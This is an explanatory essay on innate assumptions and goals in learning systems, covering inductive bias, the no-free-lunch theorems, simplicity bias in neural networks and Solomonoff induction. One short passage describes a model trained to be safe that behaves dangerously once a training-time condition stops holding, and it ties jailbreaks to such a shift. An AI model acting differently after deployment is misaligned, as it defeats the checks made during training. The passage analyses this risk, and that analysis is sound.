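# What a learning system must have built in: innate goals, reward signals and assumptions

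## What it means for a learner to have something built in

A learning system, or learner, is anything whose behaviour changes because of what has happened to it, such as a rat in a maze, a child picking up a language, or a program that gets better at chess by playing. Philosophers since Plato have argued over how much of an adult mind is present before experience begins. Cain's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two camps. Nativists about some body of knowledge hold that it belongs to the mind's initial state or develops from that state without outside input, while empiricists hold that people get it from experience. Engineers who build learning machines face the same question, because they have to decide what to put into a machine before it starts learning.

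Neither camp thinks a learner can start with nothing. Even radical empiricism, which Cain traces to John Locke and David Hume, credits the mind with senses and some general means of learning. How little would be enough remains an open question, and people often conflate two claims about it. The first is that a learner cannot generalise to cases it has not encountered unless it has assumptions that it did not learn. The second is that a learner cannot pursue anything unless it has some standard of success that it did not choose.

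A part of a learner is built in, or innate, if it is present before the learner's own experience begins. The learner's *outer process* is whatever put that part there, whether a designer, evolution or an earlier round of training.

### A thermostat that learns

For example, a thermostat might need to have the living room at 20 degrees at seven each morning. The room cools by a different amount each night. The thermostat switches the boiler on some time before seven, and the boiler runs until seven. A plain timer would switch it on at the same time every day, but this thermostat learns how early to start. It can learn this because of four things built in at the factory.

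A learner's *interface* is the set of inputs it can receive and actions it can take. A learning thermostat, for example, may have only a thermometer, a clock and a switch for the heating. It can't detect an open window, so it can't learn to treat open windows as a separate cause of temperature changes, however many mornings of data it collects.

Its *learning rule* is the procedure by which experience changes it. The thermostat stores one number, the minutes of heating to allow for each degree of cold, which the factory sets to 8. After each morning, it adds half a minute for every degree the room was too cold at seven, or subtracts half a minute for every degree it was too warm. Suppose the house needs 10 minutes per degree and the room starts at 15. The thermostat allows 40 minutes, the room reaches 19, one degree too cold, and the number rises to 8.5. The next morning that starts at 15,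 the room reaches 19.25 and the number rises to 8.875. After a few weeks of such mornings, the number is very close to 10.

*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data equally well. Here it is the assumption that heating time is proportional to how far the room is below 20. That assumption came from the decision to store a single number, not from anything the thermostat learned on previous mornings.

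The *standard of evaluation* is whatever makes some outcomes count as better than others for the learner. For the thermostat, it is 20 degrees at seven. Somebody had to set that standard, because nothing about the house, the boiler or the weather makes 20 better than 12.

| Part taken away | What happens to the thermostat |
|---|---|
| Interface (say, the thermometer) | It has no readings by which to correct its number |
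| Learning rule | It allows 8 minutes per degree for ever, and the room is always too cold at seven |
| Inductive bias | It can repeat what worked from starting temperatures it has met, and has no basis for choosing at any other |
| Standard of evaluation | No temperature counts as an error, so one switching-on time is as good as another |

Engineers usually write the standard of evaluation as a number, commonly a loss function or a reward signal. A *loss function* is a formula for how badly the learner did, and training changes the learner to reduce the loss. If the loss is the square of the gap between the room's temperature and the target of 20 at seven o'clock, a room at 19 gives a loss of 1 and a room at 17 a loss of 9. A *reward signal* is a number that the learner receives at each step, and training changes the learner so that it receives more reward over time. The thermostat might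 receive a point for every minute after seven that the room is at 20, and lose a tenth of a point for every minute the boiler burns. Switching on at 6:20 then loses points immediately and earns them only after seven, so the learner has to find out which of its earlier actions earned the later points. The definition of a reward signal doesn't require that the machine enjoy anything.

### Why the log does not settle the next morning

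Suppose a more elaborate model logs how long the room took to reach 20 degrees, which was 40 minutes from 16 degrees, 60 from 14 and 80 from 12. How long will it take from 17?

Write *d* for the number of degrees below 20. The rule "minutes = 10*d*" fits all three mornings and gives 30 minutes at 17 degrees. The rule "minutes = 10*d* + (*d* − 4)(*d* − 6)(*d* − 8)" also fits them, because the added term is zero whenever *d* is 4, 6 or 8, but it gives 15 minutes at 17 degrees. Observing 30 minutes on a fourth morning at that temperature would rule out the second rule, but multiplying its added term by (*d* − 3) gives another rule that fits all four mornings. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, construct a similar rival and ask why the simple rule seems like the better guess. They answer that logic alone does not link the data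 a learner has seen to the data it has not, so every inference from one to the other depends on assumptions about how the data are related.

*Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of a bias as any basis for choosing among generalisations other than their agreement with the training examples. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) gives a small example, in which a learner is told that "1,2 -> 3" is a valid string and asked for another. More than one answer is consistent with this evidence. A learner that leans towards reasoning about the number line offers "3,4 -> 5", while one that leans towards strings that share characters with the example offers "3,4 -> 3".

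A *prior* is an inductive bias expressed as the probabilities a learner gives its hypotheses before it has any data. Suppose the designer gives the plain heating rule a prior probability of 0.9 and the bent one 0.1. Both rules fit the log perfectly, so updating on the log multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and the odds stay at nine to one. The prior alone therefore determines how much weight the learner gives each rule's prediction for the 17-degree morning.

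A prior can make a hypothesis less likely or rule it out entirely. The simple thermostat with its one stored number cannot represent the bent rule, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise that probability. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentators in a dispute over language models and linguistics, argues that the biases of large neural networks look more like gentle priors than hard limits on what the network can consider. Commentators had objected that every learner has some fixed range of hypotheses. The reply accepts this but considers it trivial. That seems right, because a range wide enough to include every computable rule excludes very little, and the interesting question is which rules within it the learner favours.

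### Expecting and preferring

The claim about generalisation could be true and the claim about purpose false, or the reverse, since the first is about what a learner should expect and the second is about what it should prefer.

A learner would still have to be given a goal even if it could generalise without assumptions. If a thermostat could learn the correct heating rule from its log with no assumptions, it would have a perfect table of the temperature that each switching-on time leads to. The table would show that starting the boiler at 6:20 from 16 degrees leads to 20 at seven, and that leaving it off leads to 16 or a little less. But nothing in the table makes one result better than the other, so somebody would still have to set 20 as the target.

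If instead the claim about purpose were false, a learner could arrive at a goal that nobody and nothing had supplied, perhaps by deducing from the facts what was worth doing. On the 17-degree morning it would still have the same log and the same two rules, and the goal would not help it choose between 30 minutes and 15.

Mathematicians can prove a version of the claim about generalisation by counting, but people usually defend the claim about purpose with a regress argument, that choosing a standard requires already having one.

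Learning to predict requires a measure of how good a prediction is, so even a learner that only forecasts has a standard of evaluation. But that standard does not favor one outcome over another. A thermostat whose loss counts only forecast errors does equally well whether it correctly forecasts a freezing room or a warm one.

### What was already on the blank slate

Locke, the philosopher usually associated with the idea of the mind as a blank slate, argued in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690, Book I, chapter 3) that there are no innate practical principles, meaning principles that guide action. He was mainly concerned with moral rules. If these were innate, he argued, whole nations could not break them calmly and with public approval, as he thought travellers' reports showed they did. He also argued that people can sensibly ask for the reason behind any moral rule, even the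 golden rule, and that asking would be absurd if the rule were self-evident.

Yet in the same chapter Locke grants that nature has put into people "a desire of happiness and an aversion to misery". He calls these innate practical principles and says that they operate in all persons at all ages. He does not think this helps his opponents, because these are "inclinations of the appetite to good, not impressions of truth on the understanding". He even uses the point against them, arguing that if there were innate truths, people would notice them acting on their knowledge as constantly as they notice desire acting on the will, and they do not.

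Locke, then, rejected innate knowledge but kept an innate standard of evaluation. He wrote that appetites left to themselves would overturn all morality, and that moral laws restrain them only through rewards and punishments large enough to outweigh the satisfaction of breaking the law. People learn the rules, but the rules motivate them through a standard they did not learn. His argument against innate knowledge leaves open whether the mind has a built-in tendency to favour some generalisations over others, because such a tendency is not a truth that anyone assents to.

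The twentieth-century American philosopher W. V. Quine broadly accepted the psychologist B. F. Skinner's account of how a child learns its first words. The child babbles, a parent rewards some chance sound, and the child tends to repeat the sound when similar stimulation recurs. Quine argued that this requires the child to already sense more resemblance between some stimulations than between others. Otherwise, a child rewarded a dozen times for saying "red" in front of red things would be no more likely to say it in front of a thirteenth red thing than in front of a blue one. Quine therefore credited the child with a "quality space", an ordering of stimulations by similarity that comes before language.

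Quine also described how one might map a child's quality space. An experimenter rewards the child for saying "red" when shown crimson, discourages the word for yellow, then shows the child pink and orange. If the child says "red" to the pink and not to the orange, crimson is nearer to pink than to orange in that child's space. Quine credited Donald Davidson with the worry that such tests might change the space they measure, and proposed checking whether different children give similar results when the order of the tests varies. The thermostat has a quality space too, though a very simple one, in which 17 degrees is nearer to 16 than to 12.

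Quine's account of how children learn also assumes a built-in standard of evaluation, though he gave it less attention. A parent's applause can train a child only if the child already finds applause rewarding. Quine observed that Skinner's theory does not specify the rewards, and he suggested that a basic liking for conformity might be one of them.

### McCarthy's robot child

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought a learner needs to start with far more than a sense of similarity. McCarthy (1997), in *The Well-Designed Child*, argued that the world has structure which brains have evolved to expect. For example, objects move continuously and still exist when nobody perceives them. He thought a child is probably born ready to interpret its senses this way, and that a robot should be too. McCarthy (2007), in slides also titled *The Well-Designed Child*, added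 the distinction between appearance and reality, three-dimensional objects that are more stable than any view of them, parts and their relations, and actions and their effects. He complained that people had been proposing since 1950 to build a "Lockean baby" and let it learn from raw stimuli. He expected that it would take such a system a long time to discover solid objects, and he doubted that any AI system had done so.

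McCarthy did not want to build in the answers. One of his challenges was to build a robot that could "honestly" pass a well-known test of infants' expectations about collisions. Its designers could build in knowledge of collisions and knowledge of hidden objects, but not the combination of the two.

There is a good evolutionary reason for building such things in. Learning takes time, as Cain notes, and it can be dangerous when survival depends on what one has yet to learn. McCarthy's proposal has held up less well as advice to engineers. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who concluded that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". In computer vision, networks with only a few general assumptions about images greatly outperformed programs with hand-designed features, and methods with even weaker assumptions have since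 largely replaced those networks. Weaker assumptions require more data, however. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* treats the enormous quantity of text that language models need as evidence that they lack human-like biases. McCarthy's argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about how fast a learner can learn from little data than about what it can learn at all.

McCarthy's list also has almost nothing about what the child wants. Sparks (2001) objected early on, in *McCarthy: The Well Designed Child*, a commentary in a University of Southampton archive, that the child has a great deal of knowledge but does not want anything. That is nearly right. McCarthy did include what he called a grammar of goal regression (to do A, first do B, and to do B, first do C), but this supplies the steps toward a goal, not the goal itself. He also included focused curiosity, and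 remarked that the saw marks on his office wall held as much information, in the technical sense, as the facts about what there was for lunch. A sensible child investigates lunch because it gets hungry, and knowledge of solid objects would not explain that choice.

### Built in, and still open to change

An innate property need not be fixed, and Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, calls it a fallacy to assume otherwise. Some innate properties last for life, but others are only starting settings. People are born with an aversion to bitter tastes, for example, and many come to enjoy them. Still others are standing tendencies that a person can override with effort, as students of physics may have to do with their everyday intuitions about motion. In the thermostat, experience replaces the factory setting of 8 within weeks but never changes the assumption of proportionality. Quine thought the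 sense of similarity was changeable. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he described it as presumably a product of natural selection that shifts as a person matures and eventually gives way to standards of likeness drawn from scientific theory.

Some scholars would rather drop the word "innate". The philosopher Paul Griffiths argues that it mixes up three ideas: that a trait develops the same way in many environments, that all members of a species have it, and that it is an adaptation. Real traits often have one of these properties without the others. Carruthers replies that debates about the mind have always been about a simpler question, whether something is learned, and he uses "innate" to mean "unlearned". This is slightly broader than "present at the start", because some unlearned traits appear only as an animal matures, but for most machines the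 two meanings coincide. Carruthers adds that "one cannot, from nothing, learn how to learn", so empiricists also need some unlearned learning mechanisms and can accept this usage.

Whether something counts as unlearned depends on which learner we mean. Suppose a thermostat factory tries a thousand prototypes in test houses, finds that most houses need about 10 minutes per degree, and ships the next model with 10 already stored. The 10 is built into the customer's thermostat, but the factory learned it. Researchers do the same with neural networks when they *meta-train* them across many tasks, so that they start each new task with a prior already in place. An earlier process can also give a learner its standard of evaluation, and that process may use a different standard. Natural selection gave people a dislike of bitterness, but it selected for survival and reproduction.

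Generalisation requires some initial assumption, however far back one traces a learner's origins. The factory's 10 is a good starting value only if customers' houses resemble the test houses, and the factory had to assume that they do. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the same holds for natural selection, which could not have produced creatures that generalise unless the first population already had some bias.

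## A learner with no assumptions: the no-free-lunch theorems

A learner with no inductive bias treats every possible rule as equally likely until the data eliminate some of them. However much data it gets, it never does better than chance on a case it has not met. Computer scientists proved this and several related results, called the no-free-lunch theorems, in the 1990s. The argument behind them goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume.

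### Hume's problem of induction

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, as when a heating engineer uses thirty cold mornings as a guide to the next. Hume asked what could justify it, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, present his argument as a dilemma. Logic alone cannot justify induction, because a pattern that has always held could fail tomorrow without contradiction. Experience cannot justify it either, because concluding that induction will keep working from its past success is itself an induction. Hume thought that all inductive reasoning relies on the principle that nature is uniform, and that anyone who defends this principle by citing past uniformity has already assumed it.

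When the number of possible cases is finite, counting the ways the unobserved cases could turn out makes the point about logic exact.

### Counting the functions

Ebtekar and colleagues give a self-contained proof. It uses 19 inputs, the numbers 0 to 18, and the answer to each is also a number from 0 to 18. A function is a complete list of answers, one per input, so there are 19¹⁹ functions. A learner observes that the answer to 4 is 4, the answer to 8 is 8 and the answer to 11 is 11, and must then predict the answer to 0.

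The observations settle three entries in the list and leave 16 open. Each open entry can be any of 19 numbers, so 19¹⁶ functions still fit the data, about 288 quintillion. If the answer to 0 is 7, for example, 15 entries remain open and 19¹⁵ of those functions are possible, about 15 quintillion. The count is the same for each of the other 18 possible answers. A learner that began by treating all functions as equally likely therefore gives each answer a probability of 1 in 19, just as it did before it observed anything.

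The same holds for any finite problem. With *k* possible answers and *u* unobserved inputs, *k*ᵘ functions fit the data. At any unobserved input, each possible answer comes from *k*ᵘ⁻¹ of these functions. More data do not help, since even after 18 observations 19 functions remain, one for each possible answer at the last input.

| Built-in part | The learner with no assumptions |
|---|---|
| Interface | It receives inputs paired with their answers, and can name an answer for any of the 19 inputs |
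| Learning rule | It discards every function that disagrees with an observation and leaves the rest equally likely |
| Inductive bias | None among functions: all 19¹⁹ start with the same probability |
| Standard of evaluation | An answer is right or wrong, and every wrong answer is equally bad |

This learner does learn the answers it has observed, and can repeat them perfectly. But even that assumes the answer to each input stays the same, which Hume would also have questioned. A list with one answer per input can't represent a world in which the answer to 4 is 4 today and 12 tomorrow.

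Trial and error works no better. Suppose a learner randomly picks a function that fits its data, tests it on some new inputs, and repeats this until a function passes. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the passing function's outputs on all other inputs are still random.

### The line and the cubic

Most people would answer 0 for the input 0, because *f*(*x*) = *x* fits all three observations. Ebtekar and colleagues compare this with a rival rule, *f*(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), taking the remainder after division by 19. Like the bent heating rule, this cubic adds a term that is zero at every observed input. At 0 the term is −352, which leaves a remainder of 9, so the cubic's answer is 9.

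The line and the cubic can each be placed in a family of the same size, so family size gives no reason to prefer the line. Statisticians distrust a very large family of rules because some member will fit almost any data, which makes a good fit poor evidence. On these 19 numbers there are 130,321 functions of the form *ax*³ + *bx*² + *cx* + *d*, and only 361 of the form *ax* + *b*. But the cubic also belongs to a family of 361, the functions of the form *x*³ − 4*x*² + *ax* + *b*. That family looks contrived because it was chosen after seeing the data, yet somebody who happened to name it in advance would have had the same statistical guarantee as somebody who named the lines. Which of the two families does well depends on whether the truth is the line or the cubic. A general preference for low powers of *x* does not settle the choice either, because it does very badly on a function that gives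 0 for every input up to 9 and 10 for every input above 9, and that function is also easy to describe.

Ebtekar and colleagues draw a consequence for AI safety. Suppose developers train a system on safe responses, and some condition holds throughout training but stops holding after release. The training data fit "respond safely" and "respond safely while the condition holds, and dangerously afterwards" equally well. Which rule the system follows after release therefore depends on its inductive bias. Most jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model past its safety training) can be seen as changing such a condition.

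### Wolpert's theorem and the textbook theorem

The computer scientist David Wolpert published the best-known no-free-lunch theorem in 1996. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate it with oatmeal. On each of three mornings, a learner predicts whether its oatmeal will be tasty, using only the mornings before. There are eight possible three-day histories and 128 possible learners, one for each way of turning past mornings into predictions. Each learner gets all three days right in one history, two days right in three, one day right in three, and none right in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every learner is therefore right half the time, whether it expects the past to continue, expects it to reverse, or ignores it. Wolpert's theorem extends this to classification in general. Averaged over all possible tasks with equal weight, every learner has the same accuracy on cases outside its training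 data.

This means that sensible methods do no better overall than absurd ones. In cross-validation, a scientist holds back part of the data, trains several candidate programs on the rest, and picks the one that does best on the part held back. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines a second scientist who picks the one that does worst. Over all possible tasks, the two scientists' wins against each other add up to the same total when each win is weighted by its size.

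In their 2014 textbook on machine learning, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David prove a different theorem, that every learner fails on some task at which another learner succeeds. If a learner has to sort cases into two classes and sees at most half of the possible cases, then on some task its expected error over all cases is at least a quarter, while another learner makes no errors. This is because the learner's error on the unseen cases averages one half over all the ways of labelling them. At least half of the cases are unseen, so its error over all cases averages at least a quarter, and on at least one task it must be at least that high.

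Wolpert's theorem concerns an average over tasks, so it requires deciding how much each task counts. The textbook theorem states only that a bad task exists, which requires no such decision, although its proof uses an average. Wolpert also scores learners only on unseen cases, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David score them on all cases. Wolpert's theorem makes all learners equal, but the textbook theorem allows some to be better than others. The philosopher Gordon Belot has shown that in certain prediction problems, every learner has a rival that succeeds wherever it does and in other situations too, so no learner is best.

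Critics have mostly attacked the equal weights. Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that giving every labelling the same weight describes a random universe "in which learning is impossible", so it is no surprise that all learners do equally badly there. In 1996 Wolpert put the burden of proof on anyone who prefers unequal weights, and argued that learners are still equal when averaged over all possible ways of weighting the tasks. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the same objection applies to this second average, and that Wolpert must justify using any weights at all. Wolpert has since stressed that the equal weights are a tool for proving things about other weightings, not a description of the world.

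The critics seem right that Wolpert's theorem doesn't show that real learning methods are equally good. But the textbook theorem is enough to show that a learner needs assumptions, because a learner that fails on some learnable tasks and succeeds on others must have something in it that favours the tasks it succeeds on.

### Past problems cannot supply the first bias

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting proof also applies to a learner that tries to get its bias from experience, as the thermostat factory did from its test houses. Suppose a learner faces 100 of the 19-input problems in turn and receives all 19 answers after each one. Even if *f*(*x*) = *x* was the right function in all of the first 99, the learner has no reason to favor it for the hundredth unless it assumes that the problems are related.

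If every possible function is numbered from 1 to 19¹⁹, the series of problems is itself a function, which takes a position from 1 to 100 and returns the number of the function at that position. The learner has seen 99 of its values and has to predict the last. By the earlier count, the series that fit the first 99 values divide evenly among all 19¹⁹ possibilities for the hundredth, so *f*(*x*) = *x* comes next in no more of them than any other function does. Past success is a reason to keep a bias only if the learner already expects new problems to resemble old ones.

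The same authors' toy model of evolution replaces hypotheses with creatures. The population is infinite, and each creature's genes fix one function from the 19 inputs to the 19 answers. Every day all the creatures face the same input *x*, and only those that answer *x* survive. There are no mutations, because an infinite population can include every function from the start. On the first three days the inputs are 4, 8 and 11.

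If the population begins with every function in equal numbers, one creature in 19 survives each day. After three days, 1 in 6,859 is left, and every survivor has a perfect record. On the fourth day a new input arrives, and again only one in 19 of them survives. Selection has removed functions from the population just as the learner in the table removes them from its list, and the survivors are no better prepared for a new input.

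A slight bias at the start makes a large difference. Suppose that one creature in a thousand begins with *f*(*x*) = *x*, and that the rest are divided equally among all the possible functions. All of the favoured creatures survive the first three days and almost none of the others do, so by the third evening the favoured ones make up about 87 per cent of the population, and about 88 per cent of all the creatures survive the fourth day. But this bias helps only because *x* is the right answer. If the fourth input were 0 and the right answer were 9, as the cubic gives, fewer than 1 per cent would survive, which is well below chance.

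Real evolution did not start with every function equally common. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that molecules, perhaps even before life began, can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, which makes functions that a simple circuit can compute more common than others. If so, evolution's first bias came from physics and chemistry.

### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain how there can be a mathematical theory of which learning methods are good, even though no learner is best at everything. Their explanation rests on what the methods take as input. The no-free-lunch theorems concern learners that make predictions from data alone. Many standard methods also require a model, a set of candidate rules that the user supplies. The user's assumptions go into the model, and the method does as well as it can with that model.

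A standard example is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the rule in the model that makes the fewest errors on the training data. If the examples are drawn independently from one fixed source, the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule in the model by at most √(ln *N* / 2*n*), where *N* is the number of rules and *n* the number of examples. For the 361 lines and 1,000 examples, this is about 5 percentage points. The bound holds for any source and is the same for the 361 odd cubics. The opposite method, which picks the rule with the *most* errors on the training data, comes within the same margin of the worst rule in the model. So once a model has been chosen, minimising training errors provably beats maximising them.

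Wolpert does not accept that such bounds favour a method in general. They describe how a method performs on average over possible datasets when the truth is fixed, whereas a scientist has one dataset and doesn't know the truth. He argues that applying the bounds to the scientist's situation requires an assumption about which truths are likely. The bounds also count cases the learner has already seen, and he says this can be a problem even when unseen cases vastly outnumber seen ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that in practice scoring with and without the seen cases often gives nearly the same result.

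The justification they offer is relative to a model: if the model contains a good rule, the method will probably find one nearly as good. An absolute justification would have to defend the model as well. That defence would draw on earlier inferences, whose own assumptions would need defending in turn. The philosopher Elliott Sober thought that Hume made a mistake here. Every induction needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature, just as the fact that everyone has a mother doesn't mean that everyone has the same mother. Samir Okasha, another philosopher, finds a regress of small assumptions less troubling than a single vast one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are not sure that this settles anything, and conclude that the demand for an absolute justification is Hume's original problem again.

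A justification relative to a model is usually enough for an engineer, who can supply the model. The whole system still needs as much inductive bias as before, but somebody now has to provide it as a separate input instead of building it into the learning method.

### Simple data and simple networks

Neural networks fit this scheme badly because they aren't given a short list of candidate rules. A large network can represent an enormous range of functions, including ones that fit pure noise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the no-free-lunch theorems have little bearing on such networks in practice, because real data are simple and networks are biased toward simple functions.

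They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has a very short program, but most strings do not. At most 1 in 512 strings of a given length has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself.

They derive their own no-free-lunch theorem from this. If every item in a large enough dataset is given a random label, then with high probability no classifier of limited size predicts the labels appreciably better than guessing, even for the items in the dataset itself. This is because a classifier that beats guessing can be used to compress the labels, by storing the classifier with a short record of its errors, and random labels do not compress. By contrast, the researchers could use trained networks to store the real labels of most of their datasets in far fewer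 bits than a plain list would take.

To show that networks share the preference, they tested convolutional networks, which engineers designed for images on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. They gave the networks tables of data on subjects such as online clicks and airline delays, turning each row into a small picture with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures have no special relationship, yet the networks predicted well. A mathematical bound based only on how far one can compress the trained network accounted for most of this success.

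The researchers also measured the probabilities that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave to number sequences. A short formula such as (2 + *i*) × *i* produces the sequence 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially as the length of the shortest formula for it increased. GPT-3 might have learned this preference for simpler sequences from its training text, so the researchers also had untrained copies of an older model, GPT-2, with random internal weights, generate strings of ten symbols. These copies produced repetitive strings exponentially more often than irregular ones, and trained copies showed the same preference more strongly.

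An untrained network has not learned from any data, so this preference came from its design. Repetition is a very modest kind of simplicity, far from guessing that *f*(*x*) = *x*. Still, the experiment supports the claim that generalisation needs a built-in bias, and it locates part of that bias in the network's architecture.

Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute these findings, but ask what the data are simple relative to, and why. The length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-letter command for the cubic and none for the line, the cubic is the simpler function. The evidence that simple rules work well is their past success, which cannot justify a first bias, by the argument about the hundred problems. Wolpert similarly objects that earlier work of this kind assumes a prior that favours short programs, so it is unsurprising that some learners do better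 than others under that prior. Solomonoff induction, the subject of the next section, is built on such a prior.

### Why a preference for simplicity should help

Modern networks often fit their training data perfectly and still predict new data well. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call this benign interpolation. Classical statistics suggests that such networks should predict new data badly, because a perfect fit usually means that a learner has fitted the noise. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a set of images with random ones, and standard networks fitted those almost perfectly too. The networks therefore do not choose from a small family of rules, so bounds of the √(ln *N* / 2*n*) kind cannot explain their success. The popular explanation is that, among the countless rules that fit the data, training tends to find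 a simple one, in keeping with Occam's razor. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn find a gap in this explanation.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that "simple" has changed its meaning. In the classical theorems it describes a family of rules with little flexibility to fit arbitrary data. The theorems provide a guarantee for such a family even if each of its members is complicated, as the family of 361 odd cubics shows. The new explanation uses "simple" to describe a single rule, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects a single rule's simplicity with success on new data, so the familiar name makes a substantial assumption look like an established principle.

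They consider several ways to fill the gap. The world itself might be simple, but they think this assumes a lot and explains little. Scientists might gather and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns for a network to find. Or a preference for simplicity might suit particular kinds of data, such as photographs, for reasons specific to them. Some evidence supports this more modest view. Teney and colleagues have argued that the simplicity bias of common networks is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to tables of data. This seems to conflict with the success of image networks on clicks and airline delays, although a bias can easily beat guessing without being the best one for the task.

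### What the theorems take as given

In all these arguments, someone has already decided that a right answer is better than a wrong one. Wolpert's framework includes a loss function from the outset, and his theorems for supervised learning hold only if that function meets certain conditions. Counting each answer as simply right or wrong meets them, but other loss functions may not.

Suppose the learner with no assumptions must name the answer to 0, and its loss is the square of the distance between its guess and the truth. All 19 answers are still equally likely. A guess of 9 now has an average loss of 30 and a guess of 0 an average loss of 111, so a learner that always guesses 9 does much better than one that always guesses 0, although neither has any information about the answer. It does better only because a guess in the middle is never very far from the truth.

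The number of functions is the same under both standards, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other. Similarly, in the toy model of evolution, creatures that answer *x* survive because the modellers made that answer the condition of survival. Theorems that start from a given loss function cannot show which goals a learner needs, or whether it could acquire a goal that nobody gave it. The claim about purpose has to rest on the regress argument or on evidence from actual learners.

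## The most general learner on paper: Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that runs every possible computer program, gives each a starting weight that depends on its length, and adjusts the weights as data come in. Nobody can carry this out, because it needs unlimited computing time. Theorists study it because it seems to assume about as little as a learner can while still generalising. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended it to a learner that also acts, which he named AIXI.

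### A weighted average of all programs

The data arrive as a string of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time. Bits can encode other kinds of data too. Before each bit arrives, every program gives a probability that it will be a 1.

A program *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight, and the usual way of coding programs keeps the total at 1 or less. The method predicts by averaging the programs' predictions in proportion to their current weights. When the next bit arrives, the method applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each program's weight by the probability the program gave that bit, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. If one program gave the bit a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.3, the ratio of the first program's weight to the second's triples.

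Theorists usually score such predictions by *log loss*, which is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, one quarter gives 2 bits, and 1 gives 0. Because logarithms turn products into sums, a predictor's total loss on a string is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the whole string.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof that the mixture does almost as well as any program in it. Write *w*(*i*) for the starting weight of predictor *i*, and *μᵢ*(*x*) for the probability that it gives to a string *x*. The mixture gives the same string the probability

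*ξ*(*x*) = *w*(1)*μ*₁(*x*) + *w*(2)*μ*₂(*x*) + *w*(3)*μ*₃(*x*) + …

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term, and *ξ*(*x*) ≥ *w*(*i*)*μᵢ*(*x*). Taking −log₂ of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log₂ *ξ*(*x*) ≤ −log₂ *μᵢ*(*x*) − log₂ *w*(*i*)

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is the total loss of predictor *i*. The mixture's extra loss is therefore at most −log₂ *w*(*i*), on any string of any length. For a program *n* bits long, this bound is *n* bits.

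Suppose a mixture of two members is used to predict a sequence of bits that alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The first member gives this sequence probability 1 and has a weight of 1/1024, as a ten-bit program would. The second treats every bit as a fair coin toss and has the rest of the weight.

| Bits seen | Weight of the alternating predictor | Probability the mixture gives to the right next bit | Mixture's loss so far (bits) | Coin predictor's loss so far (bits) |
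|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.515 | 4.96 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 9.00 | 10 |
| 15 | 0.970 | 0.985 | 9.96 | 15 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 9.999 | 20 |

The alternating predictor has zero loss, so the bound limits the mixture's total loss to 10 bits. The mixture's loss approaches that limit as the string gets longer.

This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, because the bound only compares the mixture with its members. If the bits are random, every member does badly in the long run, and so does the mixture. But if a computable process generates the data, even one that involves chance, the full mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

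### The choice of machine

A program's starting weight depends on its length, which depends on the language it is written in. Theorists treat the choice of language as a choice of *universal machine*, a computer that can imitate any other given a suitable interpreter. If an interpreter for language B takes 1,000 bits to write in language A, then any program in B has an equivalent in A that is at most 1,000 bits longer. Changing the language therefore changes the bound by a constant, a result called the invariance theorem. A constant of 1,000 bits hardly matters over a billion bits of data, but it can determine every prediction over a hundred bits.

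A lemma in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) makes it easy to construct examples. One can cut all the weights in any universal mixture to a thousandth of their size and give the other 99.9 per cent to any one program. The result is still a universal mixture, because every program still has some weight. If the favoured program predicts thirty alternating bits and then 1s for ever, the new mixture gives a 1 a probability of at least 0.999 after those thirty bits, although a 0 would continue the alternation. If the next bit is a 0, the favoured program is ruled out, and the new mixture's total loss is never more than 10 bits above the original's. The same method works for any finite stretch of data and almost any prediction.

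Sterkenburg notes that for any two universal predictors, there are strings on which their predictions never converge.

Researchers have looked for a natural choice of machine. In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller imagined machines imitating one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely, and asked which machines would come up most often in the long run. He found that no stable distribution exists. Another idea is to allow only machines with short interpreters to and from some reference machine, but Leike and Hutter point out that somebody then has to choose the reference machine.

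### Why no program can be universal

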